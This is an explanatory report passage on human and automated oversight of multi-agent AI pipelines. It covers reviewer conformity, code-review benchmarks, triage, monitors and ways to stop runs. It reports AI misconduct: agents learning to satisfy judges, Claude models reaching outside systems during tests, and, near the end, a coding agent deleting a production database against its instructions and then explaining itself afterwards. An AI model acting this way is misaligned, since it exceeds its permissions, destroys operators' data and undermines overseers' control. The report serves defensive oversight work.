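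### When agents defer to one another

When reviewers can read one another's answers instead of answering separately, false consensus can also arise because one reviewer drops a correct answer to match the rest.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put multiple-choice questions to models after six simulated peers had all given the same wrong answer. On average, the five main models gave wrong answers to 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The figure ranged from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 to 39.7% for Gemma 2. When the peers gave correct answers in earlier rounds before giving a wrong one, the average rose to 31.3%. Similarly, models in a pipeline might be more likely to accept an error from an agent that is usually right.

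*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models conformed more when they had been less confident in their original answer, and on subjects in which they were less accurate. Reviewers therefore defer most on the questions where an independent opinion would be most useful.

Both studies used models from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues tested only small ones. In Weng and colleagues' study, the six wrong peers overturned 95% of the correct answers from the smallest Qwen2 model tested, but 29% of those from the largest. Current models may be even harder to sway. A team can check how easily its own reviewer is swayed by running it twice on the same drafts, once with a note that other agents have approved them and once without.

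### AI review of AI-written code

Programming provides the most evidence about how models review other models' work in practice. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 8.8% of them received an AI review, usually from the same product that wrote the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests in popular projects. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by agents and 10% only by people, though some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

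AI code reviewers miss most known bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs and 46–49% of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1% of the bugs, even though model judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a review tool by how sensible its comments looked could therefore end up with one that rarely finds bugs.

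Other studies compared AI reviewers' comments with those people had made on the same changes. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models detected 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three current review tools found only 1.3–3.9% of the 1,962 concerns in its benchmark. People often asked whether an instruction was complete or factually correct, while AI reviewers commented more on the file's structure. These files are particularly hard to review because no test suite can determine whether an instruction is true or necessary.

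None of these studies provides a fair human baseline for finding errors. In the last two, the human comments serve as the answer key, so people score 100% by definition and a model gets no credit for finding a real problem that they overlooked. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI and human reviews often focus on different aspects of the code. Neither Pereira and colleagues nor Song asked people to look for the same errors as the models under the same conditions. Most of the code in *CR-Bench-v2* was also not written by AI, unlike the work in Song's experiment. The evidence shows that model reviewers cannot replace human ones, but it does not show how many more errors people would catch.

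Pereira and colleagues recommend using these tools to assist human reviewers rather than to decide what gets merged. That fits the numbers, since a reviewer that misses two-thirds of bugs may still write comments worth reading, but its approval is weak evidence that the code is free of bugs.

### Which remedies work

Using a different base model for the second review can help. In Song's best round, one Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 seeded errors. A second Claude review added 8, for a total of 42.7%, while a GPT-5.4 review added 29, for a total of 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer in this test. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors on nearly the same set of work, and the mixed pair was not significantly better. *iOSWorld* (2026) found that, on 32 runs by a GPT-5.4 Mini phone agent, a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a judge from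 the agent's own model family did.

A different developer is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a reviewer will help. Kohli's panel used models from seven developers but provided only about two independent votes, and Codex made Claude's programs worse. A second reviewer, like a second gate, should be judged by how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches. A critic should also be judged by how much correct work it damages.

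To reduce deference, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding other agents' answers until each agent has given its own, and varying the order in which agents contribute. Hiding answers cannot remove shared blind spots, since Kohli's judges answered separately and still had them. Where agents must see earlier answers, Zhu and colleagues found that conformity fell when they added a dissenting peer, even one that was also wrong, or when they replaced the repeated answers with a single sentence stating what the others had chosen.

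Giving reviewers tools and outside evidence has the strongest support. The coding reviewers in the previous section, which ran their own tests, raised success rates on both benchmarks. The reviewers in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues had no such tools. Running both versions of each program might have caught some of the 13 cases in which Codex broke a working solution.

A reviewer needs relevant evidence, which more text does not always provide. All eight models in Kumar's study found fewer issues when they received more surrounding code. The tools that Yang and colleagues tested had the whole codebase but no web access. Web access might have helped with concerns about outside facts, such as an instruction in their study that told agents to use a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist. In the report pipeline, a reviewer would probably do better with page 41 and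 a narrow question ("Which line gives revenue from sales, and does the table match it?") than with the full filing and a request to look for errors.

The last remedy is to keep judge scores out of training. Training an agent to score well with a judge rewards whatever the judge accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the scores of safety and legibility monitors, and the messages between agents, out of any training signal. The phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues supports this indirectly. When they trained agents using different judges' verdicts as the reward, the more accurate judges produced better agents, which suggests that a judge's errors carry over to the agents. They did not test whether a judge kept out of training stays more reliable.

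A team that trains against a judge, or repeatedly edits its prompts to raise the judge's scores, should keep a separate judge for monitoring and compare both with human labels on new runs. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the human labels do not improve, the agents are probably learning to satisfy the judge rather than to do the work better. Following this advice takes little effort. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, which is a further reason to protect the signals that judges rely on.

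## What people review, and how much they can review well

Model reviewers miss many errors, so most teams still want people to check some of the work. Suppose twelve agents each take 40 actions an hour, or 480 in total. If people spend 20 seconds reviewing each action, the team needs 2.7 reviewers doing nothing else. If they review only the riskiest 5%, or 24 actions an hour, and spend three minutes on each, the team needs 1.2. Real teams need more because reviewers take breaks and requests arrive in bursts.

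Reviewing 5% of actions takes less than half the staff and gives reviewers nine times as long for each risky action. But nobody looks at the other 456 actions, so reviewers miss any risky action that the selection rule leaves out of the 24.

### When agents wait for people

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by the company that makes Claude, reports that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many took on "meta-work", such as monitoring pipelines of agents and building tools to show what the agents were doing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for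 a person.

Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so most companies are probably far from these ratios. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm if its work is not urgent. A team that hurries its reviewers to keep the agents busy gives up some of the scrutiny it wanted from the reviewers.

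Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for the condition in which agents produce more than people can properly review. They warn that it can exist long before any failure reveals it, because approvals still arrive on time.

### What the triage rule has to get right

With triage, a harmful action has to pass two tests before anyone stops it. The rule has to select it, and the reviewer has to recognise it:

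share caught = share of harmful actions selected × share of those that reviewers catch

Suppose reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they review when they have 20 seconds for each action, and 90% when they have three minutes. If a triage rule selects which actions get three minutes and the rest go unreviewed, reviewers catch more than they would by giving every action 20 seconds only if the rule selects more than 56% of the harmful actions, since 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5. With a rule that selects 80% of the harmful actions, they catch 72% of the total, and with one that selects 40%, they catch 36%. If they instead spent three minutes on each of a random 5% of all actions, they would catch about 4.5% of the harmful ones.

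A good rule also raises the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. If 1% of the 480 actions are harmful, someone reviewing all of them sees 99 harmless actions for each harmful one. With a rule that selects 80% of the harmful actions, about one in six of the reviewed actions is harmful, which makes it easier for reviewers to stay alert.

Measuring how many harmful actions the rule misses is harder. In this example, about one of the 456 actions that nobody reviews each hour is harmful, or 0.2%. Reviewers sampling these actions at random would need to read about 1,400 on average to find three harmful ones, which takes 71 hours at three minutes each. A small random sample can therefore reveal a rule that fails badly, but measuring a fairly good rule this way is slow. Seeded errors give a quicker estimate.

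### Sorting actions by reversibility, impact and novelty

A team can write a first version of the rule by asking whether someone can undo the action, how much damage it could do, and whether the agent has taken this kind of action before under similar conditions.

How reversible an action is mostly determines when a person has to review it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. To rate impact, a team could adapt the scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A fully reversible action in the agent's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

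*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning a form of oversight explicitly to each type of consequential action: payments, deletions, use of passwords, changes of permission and messages to outsiders. In the report pipeline, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible damage | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher opens a public filing | Nothing to undo | Very low | None; the software logs it |
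| An agent edits the shared note on how a company reports revenue | Yes, but later runs may already have used it | Medium, because several agents read it | A person reviews the day's edits together, before the next run |
| The pipeline publishes a routine report | Only by issuing a correction | Medium | A program checks the figures, and a person reviews flagged reports and a random sample |
| The pipeline publishes its first report from an unfamiliar type of filing | Only by issuing a correction | Medium, with a higher chance of error | A person checks it against the filing before publication |
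| An agent asks for access to confidential accounts | No, once it has read them | High | A person approves or refuses the request |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who step in only for exceptions need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Many errors are not unusual, which is just as serious a problem. Copying 460 into the revenue column was a routine step on a familiar kind of document. It would score low on novelty and impact, so this rule would send it to a reviewer only by chance. A gate that compares the table with the filing is a much better way to catch it.

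### Why attention fails

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise the central one in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026): the more a system does by itself, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared when the system needs help.

Several things can make reviewers less attentive. Automation bias leads them to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 for visual searches. Breaks may help a tired reviewer, but they don't change how rare errors are.

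Anthropic measured how well people check individual commands before it changed the default settings of its coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, tested on the same commands, blocked 937 of them (89%).

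The published counts also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work. Those who received more than 50 requests may also have differed in other ways from those who received few. Anthropic was testing its own product to support a decision about it, and did not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a team should not count on approval prompts without testing its own reviewers.

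Anthropic's usage data also suggest this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are safe. But by mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

### When nothing looks wrong

Reviewing work for longer does not guarantee a good review. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent fault that broke one of the written requirements. The programmers had the requirements and knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

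Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference is the time needed to repair a fault once found.

The agent's first version was wrong in four of every six tasks, so these misses cannot be due to errors being rare. The programmers readily noticed faults that came with a failed check. When the checks passed, most programmers accepted that as sufficient, much as the reviewer in the report pipeline accepts a draft because it matches the table.

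A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A team would still be unwise to assume that an incident last month is keeping its reviewers alert.

Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, but the results suggest choosing reviewers who know the subject over those who know the tool. The share resolved also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice probably explains some of this rise, but telling reviewers which of their approvals turned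 out to be wrong takes little effort and is still worth doing.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a silent fault than their confidence was. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. A sign-off form could therefore ask what the reviewer checked, and against which source, instead of how sure they are.

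### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in a position paper that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce more than a person can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts. People also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill to judge it. Developers may use the careless approvals as training data, which would teach agents to produce whatever people approve most easily, such as confident summaries that are quick to skim.

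There is good evidence that people take these shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found, for example, that some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. The silent faults in the programming experiment show what can go wrong when developers do this.

The evidence for lost skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that suggests doctors who use AI in colonoscopies may lose skill, and an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study involved people supervising agents. In the programming experiment, frequent users of agents caught about as many faults as others, which is weak evidence against a rapid loss of skill. The last step, in which training makes agents better at getting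 careless approval, is a reasonable worry, and the paper presents it as a potential feedback loop.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to keep up with its plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong or discourage independent thinking, and that no interface will help a reviewer who lacks the time or expertise. The second reply is more convincing, because the first depends on how quickly people adapt, which nobody has measured yet.

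Their most practical suggestion for the report pipeline is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. A reviewer could open page 41 and write down the company's revenue before seeing the table. A reviewer who has just written 420 will notice if the figure in the table is 460. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that this kind of forced thinking can reduce overreliance on AI, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may like such systems less. Recording a view first also takes more time, so it suits the 24 risky actions better than all 480.

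Other suggestions concern how a team organises the work. Reviewers can take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying task without AI. No one should give an approval they benefit from. A team can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that a two-minute review looks diligent can just leave the window open for that long.

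### A trial of triage in breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that triage can work comes from medicine. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared this double reading with AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

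| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row comes from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The difference in interval cancer rates is small enough to be chance, and the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. The rates and sensitivities together imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. This matches the 29% increase in the trial's earlier results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that increase and a 44% cut in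 the radiologists' reading workload.

A team should be careful about citing this trial to support its own triage. A radiologist still read every examination, including those the software considered low-risk, so the score determined only whether a second person looked. Letting 456 of 480 actions through without any human review goes much further. The trial also used the software both to allocate readers and to help them detect cancers, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from each.

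The researchers could also find out what screening had missed, because many missed cancers are diagnosed before the next appointment. Few pipelines have a similar way to find the errors that review missed. A publisher could approximate one by recording every correction a reader requests and checking whether the triage rule had sent that report to a reviewer.

### Why wrong advice misleads people and good advice still helps

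Experiments on wrong advice look much less encouraging. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people on a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

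These results are compatible with the mammography trial because the experiments measure what happens when the advice is wrong, while the trial measures a system's overall effect across all the cases it processes. The system's output may be helpful in most of those cases.

Suppose readers working alone are right in 75% of cases. Correct advice raises this to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it to 45%. If the advice is correct in 900 of 1,000 cases, the readers get 765 of those right and 45 of the other 100, for a total of 810, compared with 750 without advice. The advice helps them overall, but if it were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, they would do better without it.

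How people receive the advice probably matters too. A radiologist can read the image without relying on the software, and a second radiologist reads the riskier examinations. The reviewer in the report pipeline has only the draft and the table, which both depend on the researcher's figure. For decision support, a team should therefore measure both how often the advice is wrong and how often its own experts accept wrong advice. Overall accuracy can be high even when the experts catch almost none of the model's errors.

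### Approving actions, sampling finished work and reviewing plans

Teams can use the same hours of human review in different ways. This table compares three ways for the report pipeline, which produces 1,000 reports a day with 30 model calls each. The times are illustrative.

| What people review | Time needed | What they can catch | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action before it happens | 30,000 model calls at 20 seconds each: 167 hours a day | A request for confidential accounts, if the reviewer is still paying attention | Errors that look routine, such as the 460 |
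| A random sample of finished reports, with the filings | 30 reports at ten minutes each: 5 hours a day | Wrong figures in the sampled reports, and a large rise in the error rate | Almost all errors in the other 970 reports, and misconduct behind a correct report |
| The plan for each type of report | An hour or two whenever the plan changes | A wrong rule, such as taking revenue from the total income line | Anything the agents do that departs from the plan |

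Approving every action is the only one of the three that can stop a particular harmful action just before it happens. It also takes the most effort and, judging by the testers' 13.6%, can work poorly. It makes sense for a small number of actions that can't be undone. Anthropic, for instance, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure even with its classifier on.

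Sampling is better for detecting changes in the pipeline's error rate than for protecting individual readers from wrong reports. Suppose the error rate jumps from 1% of reports to 5%. A daily sample of 30 would contain at least one wrong report on about 26% of days before the jump and 79% of days after it, so a few days' samples would probably show the change. But each day after the jump, the pipeline would publish about 50 wrong reports, and the sample would include one or two of them.

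Reviewing plans uses attention efficiently, because one decision covers many actions. People also seem to take it more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. People also reject plans because they have changed their minds or want something done differently, so the 39% figure does not measure how many bad plans they catch. These corrections are valuable too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone, and notes that people contribute context and preferences as well as fixing errors.

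Even when a plan is good, an agent may not follow it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent that had to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the accepted range. Checking the plan and the final number would not have revealed the error, which the researchers found only when they examined how the agent had done the analysis.

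Since few people have time to read every trace, Passi and Singh recommend showing reviewers the few signs that matter most for the method. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can still look plausible when the labels are off by one video frame. A reviewer of company reports could similarly see each figure next to the highlighted line of the filing and the previous year's figure.

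People can sensibly combine the three by reviewing the plan when it changes, approving the few irreversible actions, and checking a random sample of finished reports against the filings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends combining forms of oversight according to what is at stake, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people.

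### What EU law will require

For some systems, human oversight will also be a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and their design must let people oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does.

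Neither duty applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). A pipeline that writes reports on company results would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

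The Act does not say how many actions one person may oversee. A company could therefore appoint an overseer for twelve agents and 480 actions an hour without giving that person enough time to review them. Passi and Singh warn that people in this position become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They recommend assigning oversight only when the overseer has the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. A company can check whether an overseer has enough time by repeating the twelve-agent calculation with its own action counts and review times.

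## Watching a run and stopping it in time

Software can watch every action in a run, which people can't, but noticing a problem does not prevent harm by itself. Run-time monitoring has five stages. The monitor measures something about the run (the signal), compares it with a limit (the threshold) and sends a warning when the signal crosses that limit (the alert). A person or a program then chooses a response (the decision), and the software carries it out (the intervention).

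Suppose the researcher in the report pipeline tries to ask the finance agent for a confidential figure. The signal is a message to an agent outside the researcher's list of permitted contacts, and the threshold is one such message. The monitor holds the message and alerts the person on call, who refuses the request, so the message never arrives. Detecting the request would have changed nothing if the alert had gone to a mailbox that nobody reads, or if the monitor could not hold messages.

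### Signals worth watching

| Signal | Example in the report pipeline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule breach | The researcher contacts the finance agent | Covers only the rules that someone thought to write |
| Odd tool use | The writer, which needs only the table, searches shared folders for passwords | New tasks can need unusual tools |
| Loop | The researcher opens the same page ten times | Small variations can hide the repetition |
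| Cost | One report uses $9 of model calls when most use $1 | A single cheap action can do great damage |
| Departure from normal traces | The analyst takes far longer than usual and writes in a different style | Harmful runs can look ordinary |

A simple program can compute most of these, but someone has to define them carefully. Solomon and colleagues, whose LumiMAS framework logs the same kinds of event across different platforms, count how often an agent immediately repeats an action. An agent that alternates between two failing actions would score zero on that count, so they also measure the entropy of the actions (how varied they are), which would be low in such a loop.

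The wrong revenue figure of 460 would probably trigger none of these signals, so the pipeline still needs gates on its outputs.

### LumiMAS and departures from normal runs

LumiMAS learns what an application's normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. Its first layer logs the run. The second layer uses an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the log and then reconstructs it. The network trains only on normal runs, so it reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly. A large reconstruction error raises an alert. One version works from measurements such as run time, token counts and tool failures, another works from the text the agents write, and a third combines the two. In the third layer, one language-model agent classifies each flagged run or clears it as normal, and another looks for the agent that caused the problem.

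Solomon and colleagues tested the framework on seven small applications, including a trip planner and a team of agents that answers questions about property. They recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each and tested the detector on 200 runs, half of them faulty. The main results come from agents that used GPT-4o mini. This table compares the combined version with a model judge, GPT-4o, that read each agent's input and output.

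| Fault | LumiMAS: faulty runs caught | LumiMAS: normal runs flagged | Judge: faulty runs caught | Judge: normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Misleading text in the user's request (three variants) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Misleading instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
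| Average, counting each variant separately | 77% | 27% | 81% | 40% |

LumiMAS took an average of 0.057 seconds to assess a run, compared with 8.4 seconds for the judge, but the shorter figure covers only scoring the log. Several of the measurements, such as an agent's total run time and the length of its final output, are available only after that agent has finished. The detector is fast enough to hold a result at a handoff, but by then the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

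The detection rates should also be read with some caution. When a database contained false information, the combined version flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones, which is no better than guessing. The text-only version did better, catching 71% of faulty runs and wrongly flagging 28% of normal ones. The application used to test for invented answers had a special design in which such errors affect measurements like run time, which may not happen in an ordinary pipeline. Solomon and colleagues chose the alert threshold using labelled examples of each fault, which a team would not have for failures it has never seen.

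A detector of this kind must be retrained when a tool is replaced, but usually not when the task changes to a similar one. Training takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, so most of the work is probably collecting thousands of new runs and checking that they are normal. The method probably suits fixed sequences like the report pipeline better than orchestrators that organise each run differently.

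### Why most alerts are false

Half of the runs in the LumiMAS test were faulty. Harmful runs are much rarer in daily use, so a larger share of alerts will be false. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It flags 18 harmful runs and about 200 harmless ones, so only one alert in twelve is real. At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer spends about 36 hours finding 18 harmful runs, and may stop looking closely after so many false alarms.

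At the average rates from the LumiMAS test, the same 10,000 runs would produce about 15 real alerts and 2,700 false ones. The classifying agent in the third layer cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average, which would still leave more than 1,000 false alerts.

False-alarm rates per step can look deceptively low. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 50 steps is:

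1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That is nearly 500 of the 10,000 runs. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 5,000. This calculation assumes false alarms are independent. If one odd but harmless task sets off many alarms, the same number of alarms affects fewer runs, so a team should measure the rate per run directly.

The usual remedy is to pass the alerts from a fast, broad check to a slower, more careful one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The review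 found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, and no others as serious.

The second check can find only what the first passes on. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. These searches also took place after the runs had ended, so the reviewing model didn't have to work as quickly as it would during a run.

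### When real-time detection is worth its cost

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. In the report, the need for real-time detection depends partly on how much damage an action could do and whether someone can undo it, as in the triage rule for human review. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. The need also depends on the agent's affordances, meaning what its design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one with a fixed workflow.

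By these criteria, publication is the step in the report pipeline that most needs live monitoring. An overnight search of the traces would be enough for most of the researcher's reading.

A rough calculation can help with less obvious cases. If real-time monitoring costs 30 cents a run, 10,000 runs cost $3,000. At $60 an hour, the 36 hours spent on alerts add about $2,200, so each of the 18 harmful runs costs nearly $290 to catch. The right comparison is with the extra harm done if the team found the same runs the next morning instead. That delay may do no extra harm if the error is a wrong figure in an internal draft, but it could lose the full amount of a payment to the wrong account.

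Some teams might prefer to spend the money on restricting what agents can do. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar, 2026), by the report's lead author, argues against relying on restrictions alone because they work only for failures that people can predict. That is a good reason to keep some general monitoring. But a person often has to work out what an unfamiliar alert from a general monitor means, and many harmful actions happen too quickly for that.

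### The time budget

An intervention prevents irreversible harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene < time to irreversible harm

Suppose the report pipeline publishes 90 seconds after the researcher finishes the table. A monitor flags a problem in 10 seconds, the person on call takes 10 minutes to respond, and stopping the pipeline takes 5 seconds. By the time the pipeline stops, the report has been public for nearly nine minutes, and a monitor ten times faster would shorten that by only nine seconds.

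The team could let software decide whether to stop a run. This works for clear rule breaches, but it would stop many good runs if the alerts were as unreliable as those above. The team could also hold each report for 15 minutes before publication, which would give the person time to respond. For most reports, such a short delay does little harm.

The time budget should allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. If one alert in ten waits an hour because it arrives at night, a 15-minute hold will expire before anyone responds to that alert. A report with an open alert should stay unpublished until someone answers. If the pipeline instead continues unless someone objects, safety depends on how quickly the slowest person on the rota responds.

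### Ways to limit, stop or undo an action

The hold on publication is an example of a staged action, in which the agent prepares the action and separate software carries it out after a delay, a check or an approval. Staging every action would make agents very slow, so staging is best reserved for actions that are hard to undo.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It works for files and databases if the saved copy is somewhere the agent cannot change. It discards any good work done since the copy was saved, and it can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a confidential figure.

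Permissions can get narrower at each delegation. The orchestrator may have access to every filing, but it can give the researcher access to only one company's filings for 30 minutes, and any sub-agent that the researcher starts should get no more than that. This would not have stopped the researcher from obtaining the confidential figure, because the finance agent used its own, broader permissions. To prevent that, the request has to carry the researcher's permissions, and the accounts database has to check those as well as the finance agent's.

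A spending cap stops loops that no other rule covers. It has to apply to the whole run, because an orchestrator with 20 sub-agents and a limit of $10 for each can still spend $200. It also depends on up-to-date billing data. If agents spend $4 a minute and the figures arrive every five minutes, a run can exceed its cap by $20 before anything stops it.

Finally, a shutdown has to reach the sub-agents. Ending the orchestrator's process may leave its sub-agents working, with nothing to receive their results. To shut down a run completely, the team uses the record of which agent started which to end each one, cancels queued actions and revokes the credentials issued for the run. Revoking credentials also blocks any sub-agent missing from the record. The team then has to deal with half-finished work, such as a batch of corrections that has reached some clients but not others.

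### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes booking-management software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is separate from the live system. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

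The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but it carried out the deletion anyway, which shows that written instructions can't be relied on to prevent an action. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, though Crane calls this one a confession.

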